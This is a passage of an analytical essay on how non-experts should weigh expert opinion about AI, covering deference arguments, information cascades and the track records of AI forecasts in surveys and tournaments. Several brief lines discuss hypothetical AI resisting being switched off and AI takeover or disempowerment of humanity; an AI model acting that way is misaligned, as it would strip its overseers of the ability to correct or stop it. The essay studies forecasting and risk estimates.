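Lewis defends a strong form of modesty. He thinks people should give their own opinion no more weight than the opinion of anyone equally capable, and less than the opinion of someone better placed to judge. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. They are equally good at identifying trees and have already heard each other's reasons. A bystander who knew only this would have no reason to favour either, and would settle on about 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally reliable, so Lewis thinks they should move to 60% too.

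Adam's estimate of 80% already took the shape of the leaves into account, so moving the answer back towards it because of the leaves would count the same evidence twice. If Beatrice were a botanist, he should move much further towards her estimate. Lewis compares relying on one's own judgement in that case to reading a sundial when an atomic clock is available.

The argument depends on how often Adam and Beatrice are each likely to be wrong, so an outsider might claim to be less biased than the specialists. Lewis asks in reply, "How are you better?" Showing that experts have forecast poorly isn't enough unless the outsider has forecast better, and amateurs can share the professionals' biases without having their knowledge. Someone who thinks they have found a new argument should show it to the experts and see whether it changes the experts' minds.

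Lewis thinks Yudkowsky's case requires both that expert opinion is often bad enough for a sensible outsider to beat it and that outsiders can reliably tell when this is so. He doubts both claims. He thinks the rationalists, the online community around Yudkowsky's writing, have had one big success, on AI, and few others. Halstead largely shares this low opinion of their record, though a commenter thought it was strong. Their success on AI is important here, but they could have been right to take AI seriously before most academics did and still be wrong about how likely it is to kill everyone.

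Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, reaches a similar conclusion by comparing three strategies for someone with no special ability or information: adopting the view of most experts, suspending judgement, or studying the arguments and deciding for themselves. Vaidya reduces Huemer's case to two premises, that thinking a controversy through for oneself is responsible only if it is the most reliable strategy available, and that it is not the most reliable.

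Huemer supports the second premise by going through the possible results. If the experts agree and the reader comes to agree with them, the reader has gained nothing from the work. If the reader disagrees, the experts are more likely to be right, because they are intelligent, well informed and have spent longer on the question. If the reader can't decide, they have probably missed a chance to hold a true belief. Giving the reader's own opinion a small weight alongside the experts' wouldn't help much, and people tend to give their own opinions too much weight.

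Huemer also describes a student who thoroughly studies whether moral statements can be true, then announces an answer to a professor. Few professors would accept it on the student's word. Huemer asks why the student should trust a method that the professor wouldn't trust the student to use.

The economist David Friedman, in *Me vs Huemer*, raises the same difficulty as Ballantyne: a climatologist can predict temperatures better than Friedman can, but not the economic effects of warming. Friedman adds that if everyone deferred to experts, partisans would fight to control who counted as one, and the experts' agreement would be weaker evidence. Huemer accepted that Friedman should think such issues through for himself, but said there were very few people like him. Readers then have to decide whether they belong to that small group, and overconfident people are the most likely to think they do.

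Both arguments for deference run into problems when applied to themselves. Lewis admits that most specialists in the theory of knowledge reject such a strong form of modesty, and he has to exempt modesty from its own rule. Huemer replies that he is writing for professional philosophers, who can't consult the experts' view of his argument until some of them have judged it.

### When the experts disagree

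When experts are split, Huemer tells people to suspend judgement rather than defer. If people who have spent years on a question can't agree, the typical expert is not reliable on it, and an outsider probably isn't either.

Even when experts are evenly divided, a reader may be able to find the reliable ones. Suppose 100 experts split evenly on a question whose true answer is yes. Sixty of them have studied it closely, and they favour yes by 45 to 15. The other 40 are following a fashion in their field, and they favour no by 35 to 5. A reader who knows which group studied the question has good evidence for yes, but one who picks the wrong group will be confident and mistaken. Huemer similarly allows that thinking for oneself may be best if many experts are too biased to have made a serious effort and the reader is less biased than they are.

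Lewis suggests that in the early 1940s, most explosives experts would have said that no vastly more powerful explosive was coming, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said that one was. An outsider could have known which group to trust just by seeing that the question was about physics, without understanding nuclear fission. With AI, machine-learning researchers and safety researchers each have reasons to discount the other group's views.

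In September 2026 the political commentator Richard Hanania asked what a non-expert should do about the disagreement over AI. He praised Sumner's comments on how an outsider should judge p(doom), a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. In Sumner's article he had found a 2022 chart of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100, which ranged from 0.1% to 100% and were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale. Hanania wrote that people can probably trust an expert consensus, but that this field "can't agree on anything".

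The experts agree on more than that, since roughly two-thirds of them gave 1% or more. An even spread on a logarithmic scale puts about a third of them between 0.1% and 1%, a third between 1% and 10%, and a third between 10% and 100%. In a later survey Hanania cites, which also counted extreme disempowerment, at least three-quarters of the researchers gave 1% or more.

Huemer's advice implies that the reader should suspend judgement about whether the risk is nearer 2% or 20%, but has some reason to accept that it is at least 1%, because most of these experts agree that it is. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that experts can agree on a figure, including the 1% minimum, without any of them having good evidence for it. But that objection doesn't support anyone who claims to know that the risk is below 1%.

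### Why a community needs people who don't defer

Deferring to others can be the best policy for each person and still leave the group badly informed. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and 101 people give their opinions on it in turn. Each person has a private signal that is right two times in three, and hears the earlier opinions but not the signals behind them.

The first person goes by her signal. The second agrees with her if his signal matches hers. If it doesn't, the evidence is balanced, and we can assume that he goes by his own signal. Both opinions therefore reveal a signal. A signal of danger doubles the odds that the danger is real and a signal of safety halves them, so if the first two people both say "danger", the third reasons as follows:

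| Signals the third person knows about | Odds that the danger is real | Probability | Her opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger, danger, and her own signal of danger | 8 to 1 | 89% | Danger |
| Danger, danger, and her own signal of safety | 2 to 1 | 67% | Danger |

The third person says "danger" whatever her own signal. The fourth person knows this, so he learns nothing from her opinion and is in the same position she was in, as is everyone after him. All 101 people say "danger" based on two signals. Economists call this an information cascade.

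The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they differ, they cancel out and the next two people start over. A cascade therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five. If all 101 people had announced their signals and followed the majority, they would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand.

Everyone in this example behaves reasonably. A person late in the line is right 80% of the time if she follows the others and only 67% of the time if she goes by her own signal. But when she follows them, nobody behind her learns what her signal was. A single person can break the cascade by openly ignoring the others and reporting her own signal. If she reports safety, she cancels one of the two early signals of danger, and the next person who also has a signal of safety finds the evidence balanced and goes by her own signal.

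The example exaggerates the problem, because real people can explain their reasons and argue about them. But a young researcher might join an AI company, hear three respected colleagues predict AGI by 2030, and adopt their date. A survey would count her as a fourth opinion, although she has added no evidence.

A commenter on Lewis's essay simulated a gentler version, in which people guess a cow's weight one after another and mix what they see with the average guess so far. The more they deferred to that average, the more slowly the crowd approached the true weight. Individual guesses were generally most accurate when the average counted for about 78% of each guess. The commenter had not published the simulation and warned that the results depended on its assumptions.

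### Stating two probabilities

People can defer to others without hiding what they know if they state two probabilities, an independent impression based on the arguments alone and an all-things-considered view that also accounts for what other people think. In the cascade, the third person could say that her own signal points to safety but that, given the other opinions, she believes the danger is real. Later people could then count her signal, and she could still act on the better-informed judgement.

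Lewis shows what goes wrong when people state only their all-things-considered view. Suppose Adam's own estimate is 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie each arrive at 40%. The average is about 53%. But if Beatrice moves to 60% after hearing from Adam and announces only that, the average of the announced figures is 60%, because Adam's estimate is counted one and a half times. Lewis therefore thinks that the independent impression is usually more useful to publish, and that the all-things-considered view is mainly for a person's own decisions.

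Sumner, the blogger whom Yudkowsky trusted over the Bank of Japan, seems to do this in his own field. In a passage that Lewis quotes, he says he looks for the truth about the economy without regard to the consensus, and sees himself as a worker ant nudging his profession towards that truth. But he thinks that if he were dictator, he should carry out the policy most economists favour, not his own.

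Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, set out his assumptions about AI so that readers could dispute them. According to his follow-up, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, he put probabilities on eleven claims, including one about whether aligning superintelligent AI is tractable, and got about 37.5%. That seemed far too high to him, so he adjusted it for biases and for factors that his model left out. The follow-up gives the result as 3.38%, slightly more than the 2.76% in the first title. The adjustment cut the odds of doom by a factor of about 17, so it changed the estimate more than most of the argument did. A reader who saw only the final figure might have thought Robins found the case for doom weak. About a year later he raised his estimate to 17.42%, partly because he had changed his mind about some of the eleven claims.

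### What a non-specialist can check

Goldman's five kinds of evidence help a reader choose between experts, but a reader can also test what the experts say. A useful forecast names an event and a date. Hinton's prediction about radiologists did, so people could check it and see that it failed. The warning he passed on from Christiano, that an AI takeover could come within 18 months, has a date but is hard to test, because 18 months without a takeover wouldn't show that one couldn't have happened. A reader can ask for a probability instead and track how that person's forecasts turn out.

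Readers can also compare a summary with its source. Friedman describes a summary of climate research which said that a larger share of tropical cyclones would be severe. In the full report, he found that the share rose because the number of weak cyclones fell. If 20 cyclones in 100 are severe and 20 of the weak ones disappear, the severe share rises from 20% to 25% with no additional severe storms. Anyone who understands percentages can see how the summary might mislead. Friedman concludes that its writers slanted it deliberately, but the arithmetic can't show that.

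Readers don't need training to notice that someone has ignored an objection. Someone who says we can always turn off a dangerous AI should explain why the AI wouldn't try to prevent this, and anyone who says it would prevent this should explain why its makers wouldn't notice the tendency in weaker systems first. Readers can see whether an answer exists, but may not be able to tell whether it is good.

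Some arguments fail even if everything in them is true. One reader of Hanania's post pointed out that forecasters may give a low risk of disaster because they expect governments to regulate AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is 10% without regulation and 2% with it, and is 90% sure that regulation will come. Her overall estimate is 2.8%. If a politician quotes that figure to argue against regulation, any careful voter can find the mistake, because the forecaster's estimate without regulation is 10%.

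Non-specialists can't check most of the technical premises. Anyone can follow the argument that a machine with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, but whether current training methods produce machines with lasting goals is a question for people who train and study them, and they disagree. Outsiders also can't tell whether a high test score reflects real ability, or what a company has seen in an unreleased model. Without knowing the subject, they can't easily notice if both sides have left out the most important consideration.

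## Whether specialists have forecast AI better than others

A reader who can't check a specialist's premises can still check the specialist's past forecasts. AI researchers have made public forecasts for seventy years. Since 2016, organisations have also collected forecasts from large groups, sometimes putting the same questions to specialists, generalists and the public. Many of the predicted smaller steps towards AGI have now either happened or failed to happen on time.

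### Early promises and an outside critic

The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. Herbert Simon, who attended, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines could do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, one of the workshop's organisers, wrote in 1967 that within a generation researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, although he disputed the quotation.

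Hardly anyone knew more about AI than these two. Simon also had expertise outside the field, and later won the Nobel Prize in economics for his work on how organisations make decisions, but his forecast was still wrong by decades.

In a 1965 report for RAND, Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then teaching at MIT, compared AI research to alchemy. He thought researchers had solved the easy first parts of several problems and wrongly assumed that the rest would follow at the same pace. He also argued that people rely on bodily skill and a sense of what matters, which nobody could write down as rules for a computer. He was right that the methods of the time would not produce human-level AI on anything like Simon's schedule. But he also dismissed chess programs, and one beat him in 1967. Today's systems learn from examples instead of following written rules, and they converse and translate far better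 than one would expect from his account of computers.

Dreyfus's success is little reason to give outsiders as a group more weight, because later writers remember him because he was right. The journalist who interviewed Minsky for Life was also an outsider, and he presented thinking machines as almost here. Armstrong and two colleagues reviewed Dartmouth, Dreyfus and three other cases in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgement. But five cases chosen for their fame can't show how often experts go wrong.

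Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He was closer on the technology than Simon and Minsky, who misjudged how hard the technical problem was, but he misjudged how much hospitals would still need radiologists. Software did become good at many narrow tasks, such as spotting a bleed in the brain, and regulators have approved hundreds of such products. But ten years later radiologists still read scans, and many hospitals have struggled to hire enough of them. Radiologists also advise other doctors and take responsibility for missed tumours.

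### A misread spreadsheet column

Armstrong had earlier tried to avoid relying on famous cases by collecting as many predictions as possible. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of the 95 as expert and 33 as non-expert. About a third of each group (21 and 13 predictions) expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no category of people stood out as experts on the timing of AI.

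This result came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column on how each person had reached the prediction, in which one label was "expert authority". That label, applied to 62 predictions, covered experts who gave a date without reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. Experts who explained their reasoning were therefore counted as non-experts, and five people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

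Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The smallest groups that would produce these percentages contain 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, and combining them also gives the figures for everyone. If those are the real group sizes, "others" made 8 predictions, and each one changes that group's percentages by more than 12 points.

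The sample is too small to show much, but in it people who work on AGI expect it soonest and outsiders expect it latest. We can't tell from the table who is right. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), a page from the research group that later published Grace's correction, includes a guess that a group's median date can be around two decades earlier because optimists tend to enter the field. It also says that similar dates from experts and laypeople would have been only weak evidence against the experts, because laypeople may get their dates from experts.

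The 2012 finding that two experts' dates were often fifty years apart doesn't depend on the faulty column. With gaps that large, many of those experts must be wrong by decades, whenever AGI arrives. One researcher's date for AGI should therefore shift a reader's estimate only a little. But a group's median can still be informative despite that much disagreement.

### Dated milestones

AI Impacts has since collected forecasts that people can check. For its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), it surveys researchers who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their answers with events up to 2023.

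The researchers who made forecasts in 2016 did very well. They were too optimistic about six milestones and too pessimistic about six, and most of their errors were small. They expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. Only one outcome fell outside the range of dates they were 90% sure of. AI hadn't yet beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

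Respondents in the 2022 round, most of them new, answered the same questions and forecast poorly. Nine milestones arrived sooner than the median researcher expected, and none arrived late. Three of the nine had already happened when the survey went out. For example, an AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, but the researchers didn't expect AI to play that well until 2027. About three months after the survey ended, ChatGPT reached five more that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

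The contrast between the two rounds partly reflects when Alexander checked them. The earliest median date for any milestone in the 2022 round was 2024, so none could have been late by 2023. The researchers still did poorly, because eight of the nine milestones came before they had given them even a 10% chance of happening. With well-calibrated forecasts, that should have happened to at most about three of the 32. Alexander also marks two milestones, transcribing accented speech and rebuilding a scene from video, as achieved when he grades the 2016 answers but not when he grades the 2022 answers. Counting them as achieved in both would add to the evidence that the 2022 researchers expected progress to be too slow.

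Alexander suspects that many respondents had no detailed model and gave whatever number of years sounded reasonable. Someone who always says that a fairly hard task is six years away would be right in 2016 about a task AI does in 2022, but wrong if they gave the same answer in 2022. The two rounds were six years apart, so pure habit would have moved the median milestone's date six years later, but it moved three. The researchers did learn something between rounds, since they brought forward the date they expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, from 2051 to 2027.

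ESPAI surveys only researchers, so it can't show whether others would have forecast better. Alexander looks at Metaculus, a forecasting site that gives more weight to users with good records. Its forecasts on 56 AI questions beat a simple formula based on how often such events had happened before, but the margin was only about 70% as large as for its forecasts on all subjects. Its date for a modest form of general AI began at 2055, fell to 2033 after the release of the language model GPT-3, rose again and then dropped sharply in April 2022. Many users attributed that drop to a Google paper, but several of them admitted that the paper mostly confirmed what they already believed. So a crowd with good records on other subjects was no steadier than the researchers in forecasting AI.

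Jacob Steinhardt compared specialists and generalists more directly between 2021 and 2023 by tracking both groups' forecasts of scores on standard tests of AI systems, called benchmarks. Sarma and colleagues report that both groups' forecasts were systematically too low. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the actual score was near the upper limit of what the forecasters had thought possible.

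### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The fullest comparison of specialists and generalists is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which produced the extinction estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor criticise. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Tetlock, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Hadshar reverses these two counts in a summary written with the institute, which must be a mistake because the same summary shows 88 superforecasters answering the question about extinction from AI.

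Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. The organisers next merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters could argue with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe and extinction, plus 45 randomly assigned shorter-range questions. They wrote more than five million words of explanation, according to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with the institute's research director.

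The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so for dates after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards a forecaster for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written arguments. As Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains, the organisers planned for the two groups to combine the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill into an agreed figure, but the groups did not agree in most categories of risk.

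| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | AI expert's figure ÷ superforecaster's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The gap narrows as the date moves further away, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about timing. A survey after the tournament, in which participants were asked to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, also suggests this. The AI experts who answered raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 2% to 6%, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 0.225% to 1%. On the same assumption, the experts gave 7% for extinction by 2200, only a little over twice the superforecasters' 3%. These ratios are rough because the survey defined extinction more loosely than the tournament had and only 23 AI experts answered.

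The experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters only where there were few data. Both groups put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. Geology and astronomy give some idea of how often such disasters happen. History is much less help in estimating the chance of extinction from nuclear war, and the experts' estimate for that was again about seven times as high as the superforecasters'.

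These figures also depend on who took part. Only about 30 AI experts answered the AI questions. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers who had read the full report noted that 42% of all the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a leading threat, compared with 9% of superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that entering a forecasting contest is odd for an expert but normal for a superforecaster, so the experts who stayed may be unusually open to strange ideas. Three per cent is a fair summary of these experts' views, but it may be too high or too low for the profession.

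Few participants changed their minds, and some blamed the format. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time he had forgotten his reasoning. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when no result was likely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

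People who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, but that group had five members, too few to conclude that experts who give lower estimates are better forecasters. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another's answers. They are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years, so their higher scores don't show that they know more about AI.

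How the organisers ask for a very small probability may matter more than whom they ask. In their survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people gave odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers. Even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold difference between those two groups.

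### What the 2025 check found

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. That result gives no reason to prefer either group overall, but it averages over large differences between subjects.

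The experts did better on AI, though neither group did well. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils in which AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
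| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

The last column contains likelihood ratios. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, and a reader who initially thought the two groups equally likely to have the better picture of AI progress should become about 98% confident in the experts' picture. But all four results reflect the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models. If they are treated as a single surprise, the ratio is closer to 3 and the reader should be about 75% confident, which is the more accurate of the two figures.

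Even that may give the experts too much credit, because they also expected more progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, and there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. If experts expect fast progress in every technology, their forecasts will look good for any technology that does advance quickly. Their record on AI is still a reason to lean towards their forecasts on the next few benchmarks, but it is weaker evidence of special insight than the table suggests.

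The educated public did far worse than either group. Its members scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put a typical member at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. This is the strongest evidence so far for discounting casual opinion. But the public answered a survey, whereas tournament participants could spend months on the questions. The gap may therefore reflect effort as much as ability, and a commentator who has spent years on the subject might do better.

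Two simple rules beat the typical participant: always predicting no change, and assuming that each quantity would keep changing at its recent rate. They did well partly because many questions concerned slow changes or unlikely events that didn't occur. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule. This is a reason to start from the trend when a specialist predicts a sharp break from it, in either direction, and to ask what the specialist knows that would justify departing from it.

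Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of extinction risk than the least accurate quarter. So the experts' better record on benchmarks doesn't support their 3% estimate, nor does a superforecaster's good record on elections support 0.38%. With only 38 questions, though, luck could easily hide a weak correlation.

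Waiting a few years for more results may not help much. After the tournament, the institute brought together 22 people, half of whom put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and half at 0.1%. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that answering the project's most informative question about events before 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by only about one percentage point.

Some of the tournament's questions about 2030 could still change how experts and superforecasters compare. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

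### Forecasts since 2025

The institute now runs a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), to compare forecasters as results come in. The experts are AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Because the experts come from several fields, "the median expert" in LEAP is not the median machine-learning researcher.

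In late 2025 the panel's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

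The miss was smaller than it looks, however. According to a reader's comment on that report, the set had 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14% would have meant about two. Four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in all, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. A miss of three problems on one small test would be weak evidence by itself. It matters more because the same thing had happened on MATH, on MMLU and at the Olympiad.

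By the spring of 2026, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts did on at least one measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the longest software tasks that a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. The panel forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

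The record was 1.5 hours when that survey began on 20 April, and all three groups' median forecasts for the end of 2026 were between 3 and 3.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That already exceeded the public's forecast of 3 hours and was about 18 minutes short of the experts' 3.4 hours, with more than seven months of the year left.

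The forecasts also imply a sharp slowdown. The median expert expected the record to more than double in the last eight months of 2026, then take another three or four years to go from 3.4 hours to 8, only slightly more than one further doubling. The trend rule beat the typical forecaster in the earlier tournament, which is a reason to lean towards a date before 2030 unless the panel has convincing reasons to expect the trend to break, such as shortages of chips or money.

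Superforecasters may have overtaken the experts because they changed their minds faster. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, LEAP asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. This fits Tetlock's finding that good forecasters learn more from surprises, though the superforecasters also started lower than the experts and so had more room to rise. Superforecasters' low 2022 estimates of AI progress are therefore a poor guide to what they think now.

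The two groups nearly agree on AGI itself. LEAP defines it as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047. Headlines that give 2050 as the experts' date omit this condition. The experts' figures together imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is half of 80%.

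Forecasters of both kinds have underestimated progress on benchmarks since 2021. This is a reason to move that date somewhat earlier, because AGI in this sense requires the abilities that benchmarks try to measure. It doesn't justify a much earlier date, because a system that passes exams may still be unable to do every task in an occupation cheaply and reliably, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists illustrates. Specialists' recent errors on test scores have mostly been underestimates, but in their best-known errors about machines replacing human work, they expected too much too soon. A forecast of AGI on LEAP's definition depends on both kinds of judgement, so the record supports a date somewhat earlier than 2050, with a wide range around it.

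## What surveys of AI researchers measure

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI's arrival or of human extinction, so people who argue about them often cite surveys of researchers. On TVW's public-affairs programme *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said that the median view was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The researchers he was referring to did give a median of 10%, but for a broader outcome than everyone dying.

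The figure comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth round of ESPAI. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that invitations went to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% of them, 2,052 people, replied. AI Impacts then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

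The main question was how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who saw a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 9% chance that machines permanently take control of humanity would answer 10%, and readers of the results couldn't tell how much of that was extinction. The question also didn't specify a date or whether to assume that governments would leave AI companies alone.

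The mean answer was 18.3%, well above the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles as 1%, 10% and 25%. The middle half of the answers therefore covered a 25-fold range, which readers can't see when only the median is quoted.

The median answer to the same question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinion changed much less than that suggests. People tend to give probabilities in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their answers. AI Impacts reported at the time that between a third and a half of the 2023 respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51% across three versions of the question, just enough to put the median at 10%. The mean rose by only about two points, from the 16.2% reported in *Thousands of AI Authors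 on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round.

This level of concern is also older than ChatGPT. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 round, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction).

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has defended the figures against critics of the method. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she points out that everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the fourth, which shows that the result doesn't depend on one oddly worded question.

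But the version with the higher median was about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. That is only one way AI could cause this, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median was twice as high. Naming a cause may have made the danger easier to imagine, as Tetlock found when he split the possible break-up of Canada into detailed scenarios.

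### Two dates for nearly the same event

AI Impacts asks some respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be possible, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines will be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which respondents thought each event had a 50% chance of happening.

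| Round | Researchers | HLMI | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2136 | about 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Jobs are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every job. All occupations should therefore be automatable by the time high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives, but the researchers expect this to happen 56 years after HLMI.

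*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* offers several possible explanations for the gap but doesn't settle on one. An occupation may be more than the sum of its tasks, which could account for a small gap. A teacher, for example, has to combine many tasks and decide which matters most. But machines would also have to do this under the definition of HLMI.

Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Some of those who answered about occupations may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. But this could explain the whole gap only if they thought such a disruption was likely and would hold AI back for decades.

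The order of the questions is a more convincing explanation. People who answered about all occupations had first estimated when machines could replace workers in several particular jobs. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may notice more obstacles than someone thinking about "every task" in general. That doesn't make the later date wrong. Hinton's forecast about radiologists failed partly because he considered one task and not the whole job. But picturing a surgeon could also make people consider patients' trust and hospital rules, which affect when hospitals would use a machine more than when someone could build one.

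All these explanations imply that most respondents had no detailed forecast in mind before they saw the question. A researcher who had worked out a date from chip production, spending and the pace of new methods would give roughly the same answer to both versions. Researchers' answers also tend to imply earlier dates when they are asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% than when they are asked for the chance by a particular year. AI Impacts asks the question both ways and combines the answers, so neither wording alone determines the result, but this can't show which wording gets closer to the truth.

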